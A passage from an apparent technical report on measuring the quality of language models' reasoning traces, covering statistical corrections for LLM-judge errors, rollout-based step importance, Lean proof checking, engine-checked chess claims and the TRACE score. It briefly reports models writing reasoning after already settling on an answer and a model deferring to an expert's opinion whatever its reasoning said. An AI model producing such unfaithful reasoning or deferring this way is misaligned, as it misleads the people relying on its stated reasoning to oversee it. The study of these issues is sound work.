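A corrected rate is less certain than a raw one, because the researcher has to estimate three numbers from limited samples: the reported rate, the detection rate and the sensitivity. Lee and colleagues combine the three sources of uncertainty in this variance:

Var(θ̂) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here n is the number of traces that only the judge has graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of flawed and sound traces in the calibration set. Judging more traces shrinks only the first term, and shrinking the other two requires people to label more traces.

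The quantity q₀ + q₁ − 1 is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes sound and flawed traces equally often. For o4-mini it is 0.538, and dividing by it nearly doubles the width of the interval.

With Lee and colleagues' example judge and an unlimited supply of judged traces, a 95% interval for the corrected rate narrower than 10 percentage points requires about 200 human labels, split evenly between sound and flawed traces. The number is this low because the judge passes 30% of the traces, which makes the corrected rate exactly zero, and the part of the interval below zero is cut off. If the judge passed 50%, the same 200 labels would give an interval about 21 points wide, and narrowing it to 10 would take nearly 900 labels.

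Researchers can get more from the same number of labels by dividing them unevenly. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about 10 traces of each kind first, then spending most of the remaining labels on whichever kind contributes more uncertainty.

In the simulations, the corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, as intended. Intervals based on the raw verdicts almost never did, except where the judge's two kinds of error cancelled out. On real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers, the corrected intervals had good coverage but were 18 to 27 points wide.

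With intervals that wide, it may be better to use the human labels alone. Suppose people label 200 random traces and find 160 of them sound. Using those labels to correct o4-mini's verdicts on an unlimited number of other traces gives an estimate of 80% sound, plus or minus about 12 points. Averaging the 200 labels gives 80% plus or minus 5.5 points.

Lee and colleagues calculated that a judge equally accurate on sound and flawed traces must be right at least 85% of the time for the correction to be more precise than human labels alone. Even at 90%, the correction is more precise only when the true rate lies between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition for greater precision, although Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of chat responses, so whether the correction improves precision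 depends on the task as well as the judge.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference (PPI), doesn't estimate the judge's error rates at all. It measures how much higher or lower the judge's average is than the human average on the calibration set, and subtracts the difference:

θ̂ = p̂ − (1/m) Σ (ŷⱼ − yⱼ)

Here p̂ is the judge's average on the traces that people have not graded, m is the size of the calibration set, and ŷⱼ and yⱼ are the judge's and the human's grades for trace j. The formula also works for graded scores. If a judge gives proofs an average of 4.2 out of 7, and its marks on a labelled sample average 0.7 higher than the experts' marks, the corrected average is 3.5.

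PPI can be less precise than human labels alone if the judge is poor. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by adjusting how much weight the judge gets:

θ̂ = ȳ + λ(p̂ − p̂_cal)

In this formula, ȳ is the human average on the calibration set and p̂_cal is the judge's average on the same set. Setting λ to 0 leaves out the judge's scores, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI. The researcher picks the value that minimises the variance. For o4-mini in the 80% example, the best λ is about 0.34.

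With 200 randomly chosen human labels and an unlimited number of judged traces, the 95% intervals in that example would be:

| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 80% ± 5.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 80% ± 11.6 points |
| PPI | 80% ± 6.8 points |
| PPI++ | 80% ± 5.0 points |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI always has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples of this kind. They also show that for pass-or-fail verdicts, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as the data allow. Rogan–Gladen is less precise because it uses the 200 labels only to estimate error rates and leaves out the direct evidence that 160 of the 200 traces were sound.

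These results assume that the calibration set is a random sample of the traces under evaluation. Often it isn't, because researchers who want to study a judge's errors tend to collect plenty of flawed traces. Suppose half the calibration traces are flawed, but only 20% of the test traces are. On the calibration set, o4-mini passes 33% and the humans pass 50%, so PPI adds 17 points to the judge's 49% pass rate on the test set and returns 66%. Rogan–Gladen still returns the correct figure, 80%. In simulations, Lee and colleagues varied the share of correct answers in the calibration set and found that this biased PPI but not Rogan–Gladen.

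PPI++ is the better choice when people can label a random sample of the traces being evaluated. Rogan–Gladen is useful when the labels come from a set with a different mix of sound and flawed traces, provided the judge has the same false-positive and false-negative rates on both sets. If flaws are harder to spot in one set than in the other, neither method is reliable.

### Can two models share a calibration set?

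The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the judge's error rates. These can depend on which model wrote the trace, for instance because the judge overlooks mistakes that it would make itself. Measuring the rates once and using them for every model would save a researcher a lot of work, but it is only reliable if the rates are similar across models.

Suppose two models both reason soundly 60% of the time. The judge passes 90% of the sound traces from each, but flags 70% of model A's flawed traces and only 50% of model B's:

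| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 60% | 60% |
| Judge's pass rate | 66% | 74% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 60% | 73% |

The raw verdicts give model B a false lead of 8 points, and the shared correction increases it to 13. More labels from model A would narrow the interval, but the estimate would still be wrong.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the size of this bias:

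bias = [θ(q₁ − q₁′) − (1 − θ)(q₀ − q₀′)] / (q₀′ + q₁′ − 1)

The rates q₀ and q₁ are the judge's true rates for the model being corrected, and q₀′ and q₁′ are the rates borrowed from the other model. For model B, the bias is 0.4 × 0.2 / 0.6, or 13 points. A weaker judge makes the denominator smaller and the bias larger.

Fiedler tested the problem on questions from MMLU-Pro, comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B. The judges read each model's reasoning without its final answer letter and decided whether it was accurate and sufficient to reach the correct answer. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration. For the shared correction, Fiedler took the error rates from Qwen's responses alone, as if Qwen were an older model with existing labels and Gemma a new one without any.

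These are the estimates of Gemma's lead over Qwen, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge:

| Method | Mathematics (true lead 0.3) | Biology (true lead 4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared labels | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, labels for each model | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
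| PPI++, labels for each model | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |

In mathematics, the two models were almost tied, but the shared correction put Gemma almost nine points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Mistral Large was about six points worse on Gemma's responses than on Qwen's, both at passing correct ones and at flagging wrong ones. According to Fiedler's formula, this difference accounts for most of the error in Gemma's corrected score.

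A check beforehand might not have caught the problem. Fiedler recommends comparing Youden's J for the two models before sharing labels, and treating a clear difference as a warning. In mathematics, J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, but the interval for the difference included zero. The comparison also requires labels for both models, so sharing saves less labelling.

Results were worse in biology, where J was only 0.09 for Gemma's responses. The shared correction turned a true lead of 5 points into a deficit of 33. PPI++ got the direction right but exaggerated the lead, and its interval also did not contain the true value. The cause is more likely to be a chance difference between the calibration and test questions, which Fiedler divided only once, than the weak judge. When the judge is weak, PPI++ relies mostly on the human labels, so the judge shouldn't bias it.

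The "true" labels in this study appear to come from the answer key, not from people who had checked the reasoning. If a model reached the correct answer by an invalid argument and the judge rejected the argument, the study would count the rejection as an error. The measured error rates therefore partly reflect mismatches between whether an answer is correct and whether its reasoning is sound. This doesn't affect the algebra of sharing labels, but it makes the error rates a poor guide to how accurately these judges assess reasoning.

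Researchers can't use PPI++ to share labels between models either. Fiedler shows that if they use another model's calibration set and choose λ to remove the bias, PPI++ becomes algebraically identical to Rogan–Gladen. Comparing ten models safely therefore requires ten sets of labels.

### Why a judge may save only half the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many traces the judge scores. This limit applies even with a fresh set of labels for each model.

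The theorem applies to pass-or-fail verdicts and a random sample of human labels. Its condition is 0.5 ≤ a ≤ b, where a is the share of outputs on which the judge agrees with the human label and b is the share of the model's outputs that are truly good.

To see why the limit holds, suppose that 90 of a model's 100 traces are sound and the judge agrees with the human labels on 90 of the 100. A judge that passed every trace would also agree on 90, since it would be wrong only about the 10 flawed ones. Each flawed trace that the real judge catches removes one of those mistakes. If its agreement is still only 90, it must also have rejected a sound trace for each flawed one it caught. At least half of its rejections are therefore wrong.

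The judge's value depends on ρ, the correlation between its verdicts and the human labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that an unbiased method can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²). If at least half the judge's rejections are wrong, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so the multiplier is at most 2.

The agreement rate alone doesn't show how close a judge comes to that limit. All three of these invented judges agree with the human labels on 90 of the 100 traces:

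| Flawed traces caught, of 10 | Sound traces rejected, of 90 | ρ² | 200 human labels are worth up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.44 | 360 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.20 | 249 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.04 | 208 |

In the earlier example, o4-mini would agree with the human labels on about 67% of traces when 80% are sound, so the theorem applies. The multiplier is 1.23, so 200 labels are worth about 245.

Dorner and colleagues also measured the correlations on two existing benchmarks. On MMLU, where one model's answers served as the answer key for another, the multiplier stayed below 2 except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was often well below 2, even when the judge was somewhat better than the evaluated model. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's multiplier came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its binary verdicts raised the multiplier, but not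 above 2 for the strongest models. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and neither test involved grading reasoning.

Halving the number of labels is still worthwhile when each one takes an expert hours. The limit also allows larger savings when judging is much easier than solving. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the evaluated model, with ε no greater than 1, the limit rises to 2/ε. A judge that makes a quarter as many mistakes could in principle reduce the labels needed from 1,600 to as few as 200. A judge could achieve this on arithmetic steps that are easy to check, but the results on hard proofs give less reason to expect it there.

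### Accepting a little bias

The theorem covers only unbiased methods, so a method that tolerates some bias could save more. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes one. The method estimates the true failure rate, the judge's detection rate and its false alarm rate together, choosing the values that best fit the human labels and the judge's verdicts. It restricts the detection and false alarm rates to ranges calculated from the human labels.

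Suppose people find 20 flawed traces and the judge flags 16 of them. The most direct estimate of the judge's detection rate is 80%, but with so few traces the true rate could easily be 70% or 90%. Shen and colleagues' method would restrict the estimate to a 75% credible interval, here roughly 67% to 87%. This prevents implausible estimates when labels are scarce, but it biases the result if the true rate lies outside the interval.

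On datasets of toxic comments and potentially unsafe responses, the method reduced the mean squared error, which combines bias and variance, by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++. A version that first groups the items by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. If the error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, the largest reductions are equivalent to having about 10% and 43% more labels. The method is useful but still needs human labels, and Shen and colleagues did not test it on reasoning traces. Their theory also covers only fixed error rates, while their experiments used ranges.

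### Individual verdicts and badly chosen questions

All of these methods correct an average but don't change individual verdicts. If o4-mini judges 1,000 traces of which 800 are sound, it flags about 512 as flawed, and about 323 of those are sound. The correction recovers the true 80% rate but can't identify the 323 traces flagged by mistake. A researcher who uses the verdicts to filter training data would still discard those traces, and a student whose valid proof was judged "flawed" would still have the wrong grade. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* reports a similar limit for a simpler remedy, in which balancing the examples in the prompt removed the inflated average but left individual verdicts unreliable.

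Correction also can't fix problems with the question that the human graders answered. If people label the traces in Young's hint experiment for any mention of a hint, the corrected rate will estimate how often models mention hints, not how often their answers depend on hints, and collecting more labels won't change that. When competent graders disagree about whether an unproved step counts as a flaw, the corrected rate depends on whose rule the labels follow.

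There may be no correct human labels for faithfulness, because neither people nor the judge can establish it by reading a trace. If a convincing derivation of a memorised answer misleads both, their shared mistake will appear as agreement in the calibration set.

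## Can reasoning be evaluated without a judge model?

Researchers can rerun the evaluated model and observe how each step of a trace affects its answer, even when nobody can tell from the text whether the trace is faithful. They can check other properties with a proof checker, a chess engine or a small classifier. These methods avoid asking a language model whether a trace is sound, but each covers only part of what researchers want from a judge, and most depend on a person or another model at some point.

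### What a step does to the answer

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can continue a half-finished trace in many ways, each called a rollout. If 26 of 50 rollouts from the same point reach a particular answer, the model has roughly a 52% chance of reaching that answer from there. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) uses rollouts to measure how much each step matters.

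Let s be the question and the steps so far, and let a be the next step. V(s) is the probability that a rollout from s ends in a chosen answer, and Q(s, a) is the same probability once the model has written step a. The advantage of the step, a term from reinforcement learning, is the difference:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The chosen answer can be the correct one or the one the original trace gave. Du and colleagues mostly use the original answer because they want to know what led the model to it, whether or not it was correct.

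In one trace, a model working on a competition geometry problem suggests at step 220 that it may have made an error in the problem setup, and at step 305 that the error may be in the coordinates of point A. The two steps read alike, but only the second changed the probability of the final answer, raising it from about 52% to 94%, an advantage of 0.42. The model had used the wrong sign when placing A, and step 305 uncovered the mistake.

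Advantage can also show that no step mattered, which a hint-based test can't do because it checks only whether the trace mentions the hint. Du and colleagues gave a small model 100 moral questions with and without an expert's opinion. The share of traces containing at least one step that clearly changed the likely answer fell from 58% without the opinion to 15% with it. The model agreed with the expert 95% of the time, almost regardless of the reasoning it wrote.

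### Fifty rollouts per step

Du and colleagues ran 50 rollouts from each point in a trace, so their estimate of a true probability of 52% would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Comparing two neighbouring points would reliably detect only changes of about 28 points or more. Detecting a 10-point change would take about 392 rollouts at each point.

Du and colleagues get more out of 50 rollouts per step by assuming that the probability stays level for a stretch of steps and then jumps. An algorithm finds the likely jumps and pools the rollouts within each level stretch, so a stretch of 25 steps supplies 1,250 rollouts. Du and colleagues call a step "consequential" if a jump falls at exactly that step and has at least a 95% chance of exceeding 10 percentage points.

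They tested these labels by splitting the rollouts in half. Of the consequential steps found in one half, 97% to 99% also passed the test in the other, compared with 10% to 36% of steps chosen by comparing neighbouring points. The labels are less reliable when the probability climbs gradually. In simulations of a climb spread over five steps, the method wrongly credited a single step 81% of the time. Depending on the model, 4% to 13% of the real traces showed signs of such a climb.

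The main drawback is the amount of computation required. Each step needs 50 continuations, so a trace of 1,000 steps needs 50,000. Du and colleagues therefore worked mostly with Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters in a mode that produces shorter traces. They also studied the smallest model in "thinking" mode, which produces much longer traces, but kept only the 81% with 600 steps or fewer.

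The method also requires a model that can resume from any point in its own reasoning. Most commercial models don't reveal their reasoning, as Kim and Yang point out, so usually only the developer could apply the method to them. The method needs no judge, but its results still depend on how the researcher divides the reasoning into steps, the sampling settings and the program that recognises the final answer.

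### Can a judge tell which steps mattered?

Rollouts would be unnecessary if a judge model could identify the consequential steps by reading the trace. Du and colleagues tested four Qwen judges with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Each judge received the question, the answer, the full trace and one step, and estimated that step's advantage on a scale from −1 to 1.

Consequential steps are rare. They made up 1.8% of the steps in the main test and 2.3% in a second test on problems from a different competition. A judge that always answered "not consequential" would be right about 98% of the time. Du and colleagues therefore ranked the steps by the size of the judge's estimate and computed the area under the precision-recall curve. This area is high when the top-ranked steps are mostly consequential, and about 0.02 for a random ranking.

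Even a judge that knew each step's exact advantage would score below 1, because the labels come from a limited number of rollouts. Du and colleagues estimated this noise ceiling at about 0.6 by using half of the rollouts to predict labels based on the other half. The best judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.065 in the main test, about one-ninth of the ceiling.

They then trained the same four models as "critics" on the rollout estimates. The critics scored 0.28 to 0.30 in the main test on traces that ended in a wrong answer, about half the ceiling, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on traces that ended in a correct answer. Among the 0.5% of steps that the stronger critics ranked highest, 55% to 60% were consequential in the wrong-answer traces and 8% to 16% in the correct-answer ones.

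Du and colleagues explain part of this gap by noting that in wrong-answer traces, the consequential step is often the one that states the answer, so a critic can learn to pick it out without following the argument. They conclude that the text only partly reveals a step's importance. Larger critics did little better than small ones, which supports this conclusion.

The conclusion may not hold for every judge or every version of the question. The study did not test any leading commercial models. When Du and colleagues measured advantage towards the correct answer instead of the model's own answer, scores were lower overall but rose with larger critics, from 0.028 to 0.092. Relative to chance, critics also did at least as well on correct-answer traces as on wrong-answer ones. A stronger judge might therefore recover more from the text, although the judges in this study were poor at identifying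 which steps mattered.

### Influence and validity

A step can be essential to an argument and still have zero advantage. If a model evaluating "(true and false) or true" always works out the bracket correctly, the probability of the right answer is 100% both before and after that step. The advantage is therefore 0, even though a mistake in the bracket could have made the answer wrong in a different expression.

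Du and colleagues derive a related measure that compares the step with whatever else the model might have written in its place:

A_LOO = A / (1 − π)

Here π is the probability that the model writes this step at this point. If π is 0.95 and the advantage is 0.02, A_LOO is 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.4. The advantage is small because the model nearly always writes this step, but writing something else would lower its chances by 40 percentage points. Du and colleagues did not test this measure, because a model can express the same step in many ways and someone has to decide which versions count as different.

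Invalid steps can also have a high advantage. If a model was unsure about the tank problem until it cancelled the sixes, that step might raise the probability of "one quarter" from 50% to nearly 100%. The rollouts would correctly show that the step was decisive, but not that the method was wrong. Choosing the correct answer as the target doesn't help, because one quarter is correct.

Du and colleagues found that with thinking mode on, the share of traces in which the correct answer was the likely outcome at every step rose from 24% to 61%. They interpret this as the model having "effectively solved" more problems before it began to respond. But a rollout from the start includes all the reasoning that follows. A high starting probability therefore shows that the model reliably reaches the answer after reasoning, and that reasoning may still be necessary.

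### Proof checkers

A proof checker tests validity. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, includes a small program called the kernel, which accepts a proof only if every inference follows from fixed rules. The kernel gives the same result every time, whoever wrote the proof, and running it takes little work compared with writing the proof. It returns only pass or fail, which is enough for a theorem.

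For the tank trace, the result depends on what someone asks Lean to check. The equation 16/64 = 1/4 is true for fractions, and Lean will accept a proof of it that never cancels a six. To test the trace's method, someone has to write down the rule behind it, that cancelling a shared digit never changes a fraction's value. Lean will accept no proof of this rule because it is false.

The formal statement can also differ from the intended one. If someone writes 16/64 = 1/5 in Lean without specifying fractions, Lean treats the numbers as whole numbers and rounds both divisions down to 0. It then accepts a valid proof that the two sides are equal, although the fractions are not. A person has to catch this by reading the statement.

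Proof checkers can currently cover only part of research-level mathematics, as OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts on October 6, 2026 shows. An unreleased model wrote the manuscripts, which fall into 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, a proof checker, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a company representative told Retraction Watch that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification.

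The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Lean would reject a proof that depended on a sign error, but it can't check an argument that exists only in prose.

Without a judge model, experts still have to check prose proofs. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents a model's attempts at ten research-level problems and says that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that experts later found an error in one attempt that OpenAI had been confident about.

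Even a complete set of Lean proofs leaves some work for people. In August, OpenAI published ten results, each with a Lean proof. Quartz (2026) reported that the files contained no instances of "sorry", the word that tells Lean to accept a step without proof. Anyone relying on a Lean file needs to check for this word, because a file can run successfully with such gaps. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that OpenAI staff helped to formalise the proofs, and Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock* notes that experts still have to check the translation from prose to code.

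Translating a proof into a formal language takes extra time, but it can take less time than finding the proof. For the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, OpenAI reported 88 hours to develop a solution and 17 hours to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

A Lean proof also doesn't have to follow the reasoning trace that first produced the result. If the trace contains a mistake and the person or model formalising it repairs the argument, Lean will accept the repaired version, which establishes the theorem even though the original reasoning was flawed. Evaluating the trace itself would require a record of every change made during formalisation. The lack of a Lean proof doesn't suggest that an argument is wrong, since perhaps nobody has tried to formalise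 it.

### Claims that an engine can check

Some reasoning that would be hard to formalise contains individual claims that other software can check. Kim and colleagues designed their chess experiments to use such claims. They first trained each model on 10,000 artificial traces in a fixed format. Each trace lists three candidate moves and states whether each one captures a piece or gives check, how play is likely to continue, and how often the player should win from there.

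When a model states its claims about a chess position in a fixed format, simple text patterns can extract them. The rules of chess determine whether a move captures a piece, and Stockfish, a strong chess program, supplies the win rates and the best continuation. No language model has to interpret the trace, and the result is more informative than pass or fail. After Qwen3-8B had learned the format, its stated win rates differed from Stockfish's by an average of 31 percentage points. The gap grew to 45 points when training rewarded mainly the move, and shrank to 22 when training also rewarded accurate claims.

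The method transfers to simple arithmetic. Kim and colleagues trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on grade-school problems and checked whether each written calculation gave the stated result:

| Training | Correct final answers | Correct calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 44.6% | 63.8% |
| Then rewarded mainly for the answer | 76.0% | 65.8% |
| Then rewarded for the answer and the claims | 76.3% | 90.5% |

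These checks cover only what the format includes. "16 + 64 = 80" is a correct calculation but doesn't help solve the tank problem. In chess, a model could choose its move first and then assign it the highest win rate, and the trace would pass the consistency check without showing how the model chose the move. The training also rewarded the same kinds of claim that the evaluation measured, so the improvement may not extend to unchecked parts of the reasoning.

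The results also depend on the engine. Stockfish's win rates are estimates, and the comparison counts a model's predicted continuation as a mismatch if it differs from Stockfish's but is equally good. Researchers can make the estimates more accurate by letting the engine search more deeply, which takes more computation, and can make the results repeatable by recording the engine's version and settings.

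Kim and colleagues had to use judge models to assess models that had not learned the fixed format. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored the traces from 1 to 5 on relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency. Qwen3-8B averaged 3.42 when it had learned the format and been rewarded for its claims, and 2.58 without either, though its accuracy at choosing moves was almost the same. The higher score may reflect the tidier layout as well as better analysis.

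### The model's own probabilities and internal states

Another approach is to use the probabilities that a model assigns to the words in a trace. The most common measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability of token i given everything before it. Perplexity is low when the text is predictable. If the researcher has the evaluated model's probabilities, calculating perplexity takes almost no computation. If the developer doesn't reveal them, the researcher has to use another model, and the result depends partly on how well that model predicts text in that style.

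Kim and Yang tested perplexity as a baseline for TRACE, using seven models and 39 benchmarks. Perplexity had a weak positive correlation with accuracy (0.22), so less predictable reasoning went with slightly higher accuracy, the opposite of what one would expect if confident traces were better. In a separate test on mathematics questions, they used perplexity to predict which of two models' answers GPT-4.1 would prefer. It was right 50.6% of the time, about the same as chance.

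Perplexity might work better for comparing traces from a single model than traces from different models, because models differ in how predictable their writing is. Even then, a familiar mistake can have lower perplexity than a correct but unusual argument, which may contain many unlikely words.

The probability of the answer is more relevant than the probability of the wording. Rollouts estimate it directly, and *Thought Anchors* (2025) by Bogdan and colleagues uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much the whole distribution of answers differs before and after a step. Du and colleagues object that this measure doesn't show whether the step moved the model towards the answer or away from it. If the chosen answer stays at 50% while the rest of the probability moves from one wrong answer to another, the KL divergence is large but the advantage is zero.

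Researchers with access to a model's parameters can also study its internal states, the numbers it computes while processing text. For example, they can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the final answer from these numbers before the model writes it. *Reasoning Theater* (Du et al., 2026) reports that models continued to write steps long after they had settled on an answer. A judge who saw only the text might mistake the later steps for genuine reasoning, and a probe could help in such cases.

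Internal measures also need validation. A probe can show that the answer is already present in the model's internal states, but not that the model is using it. Du and colleagues warn that some methods for tracing influence through attention or gradients have failed basic sanity checks. Other methods map the computation by training simpler components to imitate parts of the model. This training takes a lot of compute, and the resulting map describes an approximation of the model.

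### Does TRACE remove the judge?

Kim and Yang's TRACE replaces the judge with a small classifier and a fixed scoring formula, but it uses language models to train the classifier. GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet labelled about 100,000 sentences from reasoning traces with eight roles, including claim, evidence, "warrant" (the link between evidence and a claim) and "monitoring" (comments on the model's own progress). The classifier learned to reproduce these labels. TRACE then scores the sequence of labels:

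TRACE = 0.7V + 0.3C

V is the average score for how closely each sentence's labels match an approved combination. C measures how well the roles follow one another:

C = ½ × ((good transitions − bad transitions) / all transitions + 1)

Moving from evidence to a claim counts as good, and moving from monitoring to a hedge counts as bad.

Suppose the classifier labels the three steps of the tank trace as evidence, warrant and claim, so V is 1. If the first transition is neutral and the second is good, C is ½ × (½ + 1) = 0.75, and the TRACE score is 0.7 + 0.225 = 0.925. That score is higher than any model's average on any of Kim and Yang's 39 benchmarks, even though the warrant is the invalid cancellation.

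The language models therefore only classify the role each sentence plays, instead of judging whether the reasoning is sound. That may be easier, but it still produces errors. Three researchers labelled 400 sentences, and the classifier's average F1 score against their labels was 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Its lowest score was 0.55, for warrants, the sentences that connect evidence to conclusions.

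Like an open-weight judge, the classifier stays usable after a developer retires GPT-5.1, but it also keeps any systematic mistakes in the original labels.

Kim and Yang report a correlation of 0.74 between average TRACE scores and accuracy. They chose the scoring rules after trying various versions, which may have raised the correlation. A correlation between averages is also weak evidence about individual traces. In mathematics and logic, correct answers scored only 0.057 higher than wrong ones on average. On problems from the AIME competition, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 0.582 and DeepSeek-R1 0.581, although Claude solved 32% and DeepSeek 92%.

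The score can still be useful in training. Adding TRACE to a reward for correct answers and longer traces raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 77.9% to 84.7%. This is evidence that the reward helped the model find correct answers, but nobody checked whether the model's reasoning steps became more valid.

### Judges that run tools

A judge that can run software combines a language model's flexibility with some of the reliability of a mechanical check. You et al. describe this as a loop in which the judge chooses an action, such as running a program or retrieving a document, adds the result to the information it already has, and then chooses another action or gives a verdict. For the tank trace, the judge could test the digit-cancelling rule on other fractions and find that the rule fails.

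Existing systems combine language models with tools in different ways. MATH-VF translates informal mathematics into more formal statements, which other models and tools check step by step. AgentV-RL lets the judge run Python code while it works forwards and backwards through a solution. Both take more resources than a single verdict, because they call the language model several times and the researcher has to maintain the tools.

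You et al. compared five judges of this general kind on three benchmarks and found uneven gains. The benchmarks mostly test whether a judge prefers the same response as people, so they may give little credit for gathering evidence. You et al. call for tests designed to measure how well judges gather evidence.

A tool makes a calculation reliable, but the judge model still selects which calculation to run. If it detects nothing suspicious in step 2, it may check only that 16/64 equals 1/4, get "true" and pass the trace. The judge can also translate a step incorrectly for the tool or misread the tool's result.

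Tools make a verdict easier to audit. If the researcher saves the code and its output, someone else can rerun the calculation and see whether it supports the verdict, even after the developer has retired the judge model.
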